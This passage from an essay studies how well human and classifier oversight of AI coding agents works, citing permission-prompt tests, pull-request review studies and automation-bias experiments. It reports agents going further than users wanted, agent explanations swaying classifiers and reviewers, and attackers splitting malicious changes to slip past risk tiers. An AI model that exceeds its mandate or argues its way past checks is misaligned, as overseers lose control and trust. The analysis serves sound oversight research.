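Even with enough signers, it might be unfair to hold them responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share control, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash, while a person in a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it by taking the blame. Farrag and Saber see the same structure in the documents for coding tools.

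The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described the opposite danger, a "responsibility gap." When nobody can fully predict what a system will do, its operator may not deserve the blame for a failure, and the machine can't be blamed either. A company can try to close this gap with little effort by asking an employee to click "approve." This puts a name in the log but gives the employee no more control over the software.

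Blame can be hard to divide, as it was when an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame for not doing the job, but Uber had designed a system in which one bored person was the last protection against a known kind of failure.

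The objection is strongest against rules that put a person's name on a whole product. Suppose the payroll company makes a junior engineer sign every overnight update, and one update contains a malicious version of charguess. The engineer has a few minutes to check it, no access to the library's history, and a manager who expects the update to go out. Punishing the engineer would not make the next release safer, and it might convince everyone that the problem had been dealt with.

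A fair rule would therefore have the person sign only for a stated check that they had the time, skill and information to carry out, such as "I confirmed that we planned this release and that the independent rebuild matched." They also need the power to stop the release without suffering for it. A Qualified Person has the legal power to stop a release, because a batch can't be sold without their certificate, but an employer can still put pressure on them.

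The company should remain liable for the harm, as under the Product Liability Directive. It chose the tools, the deadlines and the number of reviewers, and it can pay compensation that an employee can't. Personal penalties would then apply only to people who lied about the check or recklessly skipped it. The False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly" is a useful model, because a rule that excused anyone who hadn't looked would reward people for not looking. Ruth could then fairly be penalised for falsely stating that she had read charguess, but not for missing a well-hidden back door in it.

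## When approval becomes a formality

Even when people are asked to sign only for checks they can do, they may sign without doing them. Ruth could confirm that the maintainers had planned a release when she hadn't looked at which release it was. This is rubber-stamping, which means giving approval without the examination that others assume took place. It leaves the same record as a careful approval, so to detect it researchers have to test people directly or look for patterns in thousands of decisions, and in 2026 they did both.

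### One dangerous command in each session

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people answer these prompts. The company recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

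The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. In auto mode a second AI model, called a classifier, judges commands in the user's place, and it blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
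| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A team that used both checks would have caught 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier caught alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers did worse on those commands. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If they had refused both groups at the same rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

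People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers approved the command if about five in six approved it near the start.

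There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is a general measure of human attention. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer protecting months of work would probably check more carefully.

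The classifier may also do less well on cases that are harder to recognise. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March, reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then, but in its August announcement it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

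Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent evidence that auto mode does. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from running an ordinary-looking command that installs a malicious package. Ruth's agent ran a similar risk when it added charguess. The 13.6% and 89% figures are little help in judging that kind of danger.

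A prompt about one command also differs from a request to approve a release. The testers saw dozens of prompts about small technical steps while trying to do something else. A maintainer approves releases far less often and can ask a simple question, such as whether anybody planned this one. The study is good evidence that frequent prompts about details protect people very little, but it doesn't show that TanStack's maintainers would have approved 84 versions they had never heard of.

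### Prompts and plans

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% it reported in March. This alone doesn't prove that they have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts.

Part of the difference must come from users rejecting safe plans because they would rather do the work another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. Still, a plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes, in ordinary language, something the user has an opinion about. It also arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy. If Ruth had read her agent's plan for the bug fix, she could have objected to a new dependency before the agent wrote any code that relied on it.

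Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation that treats these prompts as human approval may therefore be relying on prompts that nobody saw.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Pull requests are a better guide to how people approve software, because a merge changes the shared code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review.

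The other 12,975 had at least one review. AI systems alone reviewed 7,625 of them (58.8%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10.1%), and both reviewed 4,034 (31.1%). The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, but its table gives 31.1%, which matches the counts. People visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of all the agents' pull requests.

Someone may still have looked at the rest. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their count misses maintainers who read a change and approved it without commenting. The choice of projects also matters a great deal. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, only 28.9% of the agents' pull requests lacked a review, compared with 34.5% of the people's. People took part in reviews at about the same rate for both groups, around 30%.

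About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in these repositories were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A long discussion under an agent's change may therefore record someone directing the work and contain little independent judgement of the result.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 repositories until February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By the end of the period, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% or so for pull requests by people. Projects also seemed to decide which changes needed review. Over the whole period, projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but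 only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

In many cases, though, the reviewer was the person who had started the agent. Averaging across projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of the agents' merged pull requests. The author was the only human in the discussion for 21.5% of pull requests by people. Only 4.6% of the agents' changes had one other human reviewer, compared with 18.7% of the people's.

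This counts as independent review only if the agent is treated as the change's author. If the agent is a tool, the developer who started it is checking their own work. The second reading fits tablewright better, because Ruth had given the agent its instruction.

### Whether reviewers grow laxer

Counting reviews doesn't show how careful they are. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in individual behaviour by comparing the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents.

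The share of reviews that approved the change, rather than asking for changes or only commenting, rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on particular lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79, though the pull requests had not become smaller. In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the first half of 2025, so reviewers weren't just becoming more generous to everyone.

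Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, meaning reviewers inspect less after many uneventful approvals. But they had no direct measure of code quality. Coding agents improved during 2025, and a reviewer who sees better code ought to approve more of it and find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues report that experience predicted approval better than the calendar date, which would count against better code as the explanation. That comparison is shaky, because any one reviewer's experience and the date always increase together.

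*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, weakens the case further. It confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how informative the comments were. Later comments were about as long as earlier ones, with as varied a vocabulary, as many references to specific code and as many suggestions that the author could act on. Reviewers seem to have written fewer comments of similar quality, which could mean that they put in less effort or that they found less to complain about.

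These studies look more contradictory than they are, because they counted different things at different times:

| | What it counted | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All agents' pull requests in popular repositories, merged or not | January to July 2025 | 61.4% had no recorded review |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged pull requests in repositories used by both agents and people | Mainly May 2025 to February 2026 | Share with no human review fell from over 50% to about 12% |
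| Yu and colleagues | Reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agents' pull requests | January to July 2025 | Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% |

Projects can start reviewing more of their agents' work while each reviewer spends less effort on each change. The extra reviews could even cause the drop in effort. The periods studied also barely overlap, since the data on individual reviewers end at about the time review became more common.

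Other measures suggest that people sometimes review AI-written code more closely than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% of the 239 practitioners said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. While doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. People may well hold these standards but apply them less strictly after many reviews.

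None of this work measured how many faults reviewers missed. It is fairly well established that humans now look at most agents' merged changes in active public projects. They may plausibly be looking less carefully than before, but this is unproven.

### Following the agent's lead

A reviewer can also read everything and still leave the decision to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) sets out to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

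*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the experiment in full. Fifty professional analysts used an AI coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, they had to choose between two defensible methods. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

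Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the final recommendation, but its effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Afterwards, more than half the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

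The experiment shows that a person can sincerely claim as their own a decision that a coin flip largely settled. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that experts would accept a bad argument as readily. Many choices in software also have more than one defensible option. Ruth's agent could have written the code for guessing character sets itself or used another library, and if it had explained why charguess was best, she would probably have given its reasons as her own.

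Labelling code as AI-written may not make reviewers more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. It made no clear difference whether they were told that a person or an AI system had written it. But they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which suggests that the difficulty of the check matters more than the reviewer's opinion of the author.

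### Robo-signing

The best-documented case of mass rubber-stamping involved sworn statements by named people. In about half of US states, a lender normally has to go to court to seize a home. It usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of facts such as the amount owed. After house prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, lenders and the companies that managed their loans needed enormous numbers of these affidavits.

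Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 affidavits and other foreclosure documents a month. In a full-time job, that is roughly one a minute. He didn't check the facts he was swearing to. A notary's stamp, the paper equivalent of proof of presence, falsely certified that he had sworn in front of the notary. A Florida court had penalised GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006, but the practice continued.

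At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, employees signed other people's names. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 over a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents, and was sentenced to five years in prison. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over document-signing abuses and other misconduct.

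Most of the affidavits were probably right on the main point. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But they also found foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a new payment plan. If most documents are true, someone who signs them without looking will usually be right, but will have no warning when one is false.

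Courts had almost everything that advocates of human signatures ask for. The signer was a real person authorised by the company, the statement was specific, and lying in it was a crime. But none of this gave Stephan time to read what he signed. His signature didn't show what he had done before signing, but it identified him to homeowners' lawyers, who exposed the practice by questioning him under oath.

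### Ritual review

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that AI-written code will push software teams into the same position. They use "ritual review" for a review in which someone still approves or rejects a change, but the decision no longer depends on understanding it.

They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the available time what the decision involves and how it could go wrong. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code itself, so an expert can lack it. A decision *D* falls into a responsibility vacuum when

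*D* took effect, and nobody had both authority over *D* and capacity for *D*.

Stephan was authorized to swear to affidavits he couldn't verify, and a clerk who could have verified one from the open loan file had no authority to swear to it. A software reviewer may approve a change because the automated tests passed, although the tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. After a failure, each person can point to the person or system before them in the chain and correctly say that they did their own job.

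Romanchuk and Bondar claim that approval becomes a formality once changes arrive sufficiently faster than people can understand them, and that adding automated checks makes this worse. A reviewer with five minutes and twenty passed checks will look at the check results, because they are much quicker to read than the code, and after a while the team stops expecting anyone to do more.

The argument is conceptual, with no data, and the evidence supports only part of it. It involves a sudden change past a threshold, but Yu and colleagues tested for abrupt shifts in approval rates and found that a gradual trend fitted better. Volume can't be the whole explanation either, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. And more automation can make software safer while making human understanding worse. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 800 commands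 that the testers had approved. If every tester had stopped reading because of the classifier, the team would have missed 6 commands that the testers caught.

Their point about responsibility is stronger, because passing tests, however many, don't give the approver an understanding of the change. They see three options. A team can slow down until people can keep up, make somebody answerable for a whole batch or system instead of each change, or let the system decide and have the organisation accept liability. The person who answers for a batch would resemble the Qualified Person who certifies medicines, provided they had real evidence about how the batch was made.

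### Asking less often

Reducing the number of requests is the remedy for inattention with the most evidence behind it. In Anthropic's study, people caught so few dangerous commands that replacing them with the classifier would have had large benefits and few drawbacks. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, but it also supports reducing requests. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default in the terminal and in VS Code, so many users see few prompts unless they ask for them.

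Asking less often doesn't by itself make people pay attention when they are asked. Nobody seems to have tested whether someone who gets one request a day examines it more carefully than someone who gets fifty. The 17% detection rate early in a session suggests that fewer requests alone might help only modestly. The remaining requests also have to be about something the person can judge, such as a plan.

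### Planting test cases

Organisations can occasionally plant a bad change to see whether the reviewer notices. Airport security does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Anthropic's vendor used the same method to measure attention, and it worked well for that purpose. No comparable study shows that planted changes make code reviewers more careful.

Planting faulty changes among the ones reviewers must approve might help them catch real faults. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get worse at looking, and planted faults would give reviewers more to find.

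*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, and caught two-thirds of them. That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, though the players, commands and conditions were all different.

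Expecting threats also made players suspicious of harmless commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. They still missed threats they had to look up. The most frequently missed was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. The command looks harmless, but the log just above it showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Some planted cases would therefore need to be ones the reviewer can catch only by opening another file.

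Planted cases also need the reviewers' agreement. In 2021 the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed patches without telling them. A company can tell reviewers that it plants cases without saying when, and have software block those cases from being merged. Volunteers like Ruth might reasonably refuse to spend their evenings on fake pull requests.

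### Using a reviewer who did not start the agent

Requiring another reviewer would address the 40.1% of agents' changes that only the person who started the agent had looked at. It would presumably catch more faults, but no study of agents' pull requests has compared the faults that the two kinds of reviewer find. This is a fairly safe inference for mistakes in the instructions. Another maintainer of tablewright could have asked why a small fix needed a new dependency, but Ruth had already accepted the agent's approach by the time she read the code.

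A new reviewer can still absorb the agent's arguments from its description of the change. Anthropic addressed a similar problem in its classifier by removing the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that the agent couldn't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic found that including those explanations, together with the results of the agent's actions, made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. People may respond differently, but having them read the change before the agent's description would take little effort.

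Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by one person, but they tested neither. A drawback of rotation is that a reviewer new to the code may be alert but not know enough to see what is wrong. A long run of approvals may just mean that the changes were good, so it justifies rechecking a few of them but doesn't prove carelessness.

### Recording reasons

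Coding tools could ask approvers to write down why they approved, but a written reason is weak evidence that they thought for themselves. The analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment gave fluent reasons that came mostly from the agent. Approvers can also have an AI write the reason. The wording also wouldn't reliably show that a reviewer had stopped paying attention, since comments on agents' pull requests stayed just as detailed while approvals rose.

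An approval record is more useful if the approver can't fill it in without doing the check. Someone can write "I reviewed this and it looks correct" about any change, but "The independent rebuild gave the hash beginning 9c41" can be wrong, and software can compare it with the real hash. If software can make the whole comparison, though, having a person copy out the answer adds little, so the record should focus on what only the person knows.

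For a release, that is mainly what the maintainers meant to publish. Ruth could write down what version 4.3 should contain before she opens the release queue or reads the agent's summary, then explain any difference. The agent could still persuade her. In the experiment with analysts, the agent's preference made people 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. But the record would show that she had changed her mind, and another maintainer could ask her why.

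## Whether human approval can keep up with the volume

Ruth might take ten minutes to write down what version 4.3 should contain, which is no burden for a library with a few releases a year, but she couldn't do it for 40 changes a day. How carefully an organisation can approve changes depends on how many arrive, how long each one takes to judge, and how many people can judge them.

### How many changes there are

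GitHub's users merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to 30 September 2026, or about 3.5 million a day (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Two years earlier, the annual total was 402 million (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). In September 2026, agents drafted 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40% in those six months, counting only the agents GitHub can detect.

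The number of commits seems to have grown even faster, but the figures are less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold rise in a year, to 7.4 billion a month. GitHub's *Octoverse* for 2025 put that year's commits at nearly 1 billion, while the 2026 edition gives 12.9 billion for roughly the same period, so GitHub has presumably changed what it counts. An agent can also save its work in dozens of commits while writing one change, so merged pull requests are a better guide to how many decisions people face.

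Far fewer packages reach the registries. PyPI's review of 2025 counted more than 3.9 million new files, or almost 11,000 a day. The number of releases was lower, because one release often includes several files.

The pressure is greatest inside single organisations. GitHub (2026) mentions repositories that handle many thousands of pull requests a day. Anthropic (2026) averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and reported more than 30,000 a day by September. The September figure looks like a peak, not an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a company chart that shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 would be nearly seven times the May figure. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) reports that critics doubt people can meaningfully check so many changes.

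### How long a review takes

Sadowski and colleagues (2018) found in *Modern Code Review* that developers at Google reviewed a median of four changes a week and spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on reviewing. Dividing one median by the other gives only a rough estimate of 40 minutes per change, and the study predates coding agents.

In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code-review software, examined about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer faults per line than average. Ruth read 40 lines in five minutes, or 480 an hour, which is slightly too fast. At 450 lines an hour, she would need about nine hours to read a 4,000-line library like charguess.

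Public records don't show how long people spend reviewing agents' changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests are merged several times faster than people's and get less discussion per line. But when a pull request closes after ten minutes, a reviewer may have spent all ten minutes reading it or may not have read it at all.

At 40 minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 20,000 hours, a full day's work for 2,500 people. Reviewing the 3.5 million daily merges across GitHub would occupy about 290,000 full-time reviewers, a small share of the more than 180 million developers GitHub counted in 2025. But tablewright is still short of reviewers, because those developers mostly don't know its code and have no reason to read it.

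### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose ten people at the payroll company each have two hours a day for reviews, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. Together they can handle 40 changes a day. In general,

share of capacity used = (changes per day × minutes per change) / (reviewers × minutes each has per day).

A team falls behind when changes arrive faster than it can review them. If it can review 40 changes a day and receives 80, the queue grows by 40 a day, and 800 changes are waiting after 20 working days. Delays start well before the team reaches full capacity, because changes arrive in bursts. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from submission to decision is the average review time divided by (1 − share of capacity used). If reviews average 30 minutes, a decision takes an average of two working hours at 75% of capacity and ten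 at 95%.

Few companies would let the queue grow for long, so reviewers would probably spend less time on each change. The table shows the estimated effect, assuming that 2% of changes contain a serious fault and that a reviewer who spends *m* minutes on such a change notices the fault with probability 1 − e^(−*m*/20), which is 78% after half an hour. Both assumptions are illustrative, not measured.

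| Changes per day | Time for each | Share of faults caught | Faults caught per month | Faults let through per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 minutes | 78% | 12 | 4 |
| 80 | 15 minutes | 53% | 17 | 15 |
| 400 | 3 minutes | 14% | 22 | 138 |
| 4,000 | 18 seconds | 1.5% | 24 | 1,576 |

When the number of changes rises tenfold, nearly 40 times as many faults get through. The team never catches more than 24 faults a month, however many changes arrive, because it has only 20 hours of attention a day. Better agents would only partly offset the higher volume. If volume rose tenfold while the fault rate fell tenfold, to 0.2%, about 14 faults a month would get through, compared with 4 at the original volume and fault rate.

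The table also overstates how much quick reviews catch. A reviewer normally needs a few minutes to work out what a change is for. If reviewers catch nothing in the first five minutes, they will catch nothing by spending three minutes on each of 400 changes. The team would do better to pick 40 of the 400 at random, spend half an hour on each, and leave the other 360 unread. It would then catch about 11 faults a month.

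Some teams may already be reviewing a smaller share of their pull requests. Trellis (2026) reports that comments per pull request on one team fell from 0.67 to 0.51, but only from 0.89 to 0.84 on the pull requests that somebody reviewed. If unreviewed pull requests have no comments, the share that got a review fell from about 75% to about 61%.

At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion. That is better than the model predicts for a team with fixed attention, and suggests that Honeycomb's checks held up. Still, its customers presumably care more about the total number of incidents than about the rate per merge.

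A project can also limit how many changes arrive, and GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a feature that does this. Limits make sense for volunteers like Ruth, who can't hire more reviewers, but they disadvantage newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 repositories in which one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. A company that pays for its own agents can simply give them less work.

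### Sorting changes by risk

Choosing the 40 changes at random wastes much of the reviewers' time. If half of the faults were in a tenth of the changes, and the team could pick out that tenth, reviewers working the same 20 hours a day would catch about 57 faults a month instead of 11. This is the argument for risk tiers, rules that give some kinds of change more scrutiny than others.

A review is worth its cost when

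chance of a fault × chance of catching it × damage avoided > cost of the review.

A half-hour review, with five minutes spent getting started, has a 71% chance of catching a fault and costs $50. At that rate, a change that could do $500,000 of damage is worth reviewing if it has more than about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being faulty. A change that could do only $500 of damage would need a 14% chance. Potential damage therefore matters more than how confident anyone feels about the code, and people can often estimate it without reading the code, by checking whether the change affects payments, logins, dependencies or the release workflow.

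The people who would have to deal with the damage should write the rules that assign tiers, and an ordinary program should apply them. Neither the agent that wrote a change nor the engineer waiting for it should choose its tier. Size is a poor basis for a tier, as the change that opened dforge-mcp's releases to an intruder was three lines long. A change that touches several files should get the highest tier that any of them requires, which will put more of the agents' work in the upper tiers. According to Rojas, 87% of agents' pull requests on GitHub change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent.

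Some changes will still end up in the wrong tier. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 7,200 changes that go unread each month (360 a day) belonged in the top tier, or about seven, and 2% of those contain a fault that costs $500,000. The expected loss is $72,000 a month, of which reviews could have prevented about $51,000. Reading all 7,200 changes to find those seven would cost $360,000, so it's better to accept the loss or improve the rules. If a fault could cost $5 million, however, reading everything would pay for itself.

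That calculation accounts only for accidents. An attacker who knows the rules will aim for the lowest tier, perhaps by splitting a harmful change into several that look trivial. Reviewers should therefore read at least some of the changes in every tier.

### What random samples can find

If a fraction *p* of changes is faulty, and someone examines *n* of them at random and recognises every fault, the chance of finding at least one is

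1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 0.1% of changes are faulty, reviewers who check a sample of 3,000 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. The sample needed is about the same size for 100,000 changes as for 100 million, so the amount of reviewing needed to measure a process doesn't grow with its volume.

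But the same 3,000 reviews would almost certainly miss an attack. If someone plants one malicious change among a million, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to examine 950,000 changes. The payroll company can use sampling to check whether its agents are usually careful, but to protect against someone like Jia Tan at xz, it needs controls that cover every release.

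The reviewers also have to recognise the faults in the sample. If they notice half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. If they notice only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it falls to about 34%, and finding no faults in the sample would mean very little. Planting a few known faults in the sample would show roughly what share the reviewers notice.

Reviewing the sample also takes a lot of time. At half an hour each, 3,000 reviews take 1,500 hours, which is all of the payroll company's reviewing time for 75 days. A company that merges 30,000 changes a day could easily spare those hours, but a small team would have to accept a looser limit, such as 1% from 300 reviews.

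### Loosening control in stages

An organisation can start by requiring human approval for everything and relax that rule only as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

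| Patients | What the physician does | Highest error rate consistent with no errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | 3% after 100 |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% after 500 |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the rule of three and is not part of the pilot. A perfect record over 500 patients would rule out an error rate of 1% but not one of 0.5%. That may be good enough for a system that prescribes acne creams, which seldom do serious or lasting harm, but it wouldn't be for one that prescribes heart medicine.

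The payroll company could copy the scheme for a narrow kind of change, such as updates to its help pages. The analogy is weaker for software in general. A bad prescription harms one patient, but a bad release can reach thousands of companies overnight, so reviewing it afterwards helps only if somebody can undo the damage. The 500 prescriptions are also much alike, whereas 500 good bug fixes are little evidence of how well an agent would redesign the login system.

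A record also applies only to the system it was collected on. When the vendor replaces the model, the payroll company should go back at least one stage. Anthropic released new models roughly every month in the spring and summer of 2026, so a small team might never collect enough reviews of one model to reach the last stage. It could partly compensate by testing each new model on old changes whose faults the team already knows.

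### Signing for a batch or a policy

One signature can cover many changes. If the payroll company releases its software once a week, somebody can sign for each release rather than for each of the 400 changes made every day. That person would rely on test results and tier rules, much as a Qualified Person relies on a factory's records. One verification summary could also cover hundreds of dependencies.

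The signature should cover the combined result, because changes that are harmless separately can fail together, and the software that combines them can also fail. GitHub acknowledged that a fault in its merge queue, which merges approved pull requests in order, produced incorrect commits in April when it handled certain groups of more than one pull request. People had approved each pull request but not the resulting commits.

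Signing a policy lets a person cover more changes with the same attention, since the policy may accept changes for months. To sign honestly, they need to know how often the policy accepts faulty changes. A rule that accepts 10,000 changes a month with a fault rate of 0.1% will let through about ten faults, and the signer should include that number in the statement, along with the sample it came from. An executive can understand a statement like "I accept about ten faults a month in help pages and none of these changes can touch payments," and a later audit can show if it was wrong.

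### AI reviewers and tests

AI reviewers can read every change, and companies already let them block some. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, sends each proposed change to up to seven specialised AI reviewers, in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are, and posts one comment. The system has handled tens of thousands of changes and can approve or block them. Cloudflare calls the system's accuracy impressive, but this is the company's own assessment.

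Outside evidence on automated reviewers is less favorable. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agents' pull requests on GitHub that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 with only automated comments and 68.4% of the 1,176 with only human comments. In 60.2% of the 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging, at most 30% of the automated comments raised a significant problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or a design fault.

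Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but they measured noise only in abandoned pull requests, so their data can't show whether successful ones had better comments. A pull request may also have had only automated comments because no person was interested in it. They also identified significant comments by keywords, which can miss useful remarks in plain words. They cite more persuasive evidence from another study, in which developers acted on 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of automated ones. The comments date from the early months of coding agents, so the reviewing tools have probably improved since.

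An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms can still save people a lot of reading. Suppose ten of 10,000 changes are faulty, and the reviewer flags 90% of the faulty changes and 5% of the good ones. It will flag about 509 changes, of which only nine will be faulty. People would be wrong to trust any single warning, but they would have about 509 changes to read instead of 10,000. After 50 false alarms in a row, however, they may stop reading the flagged changes properly.

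A second AI reviewer may also miss the tenth fault. Chowdhury and colleagues mention the concern that automated reviewers often check code from the same provider's agents. Two models with similar training may miss the same faults, so a team gets more from a check that works differently, such as a conventional security scanner or a test.

A machine can run thousands of tests on every change and get the same answer each time. But tests miss problems their author didn't think of, as in tablewright's bug fix. A team can measure part of this weakness by mutation testing, in which a program breaks the code in many small ways and counts how often the tests fail. This measures how thoroughly the tests check the code, but not whether the code does what the user wanted.

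### Whether to believe an agent's own report

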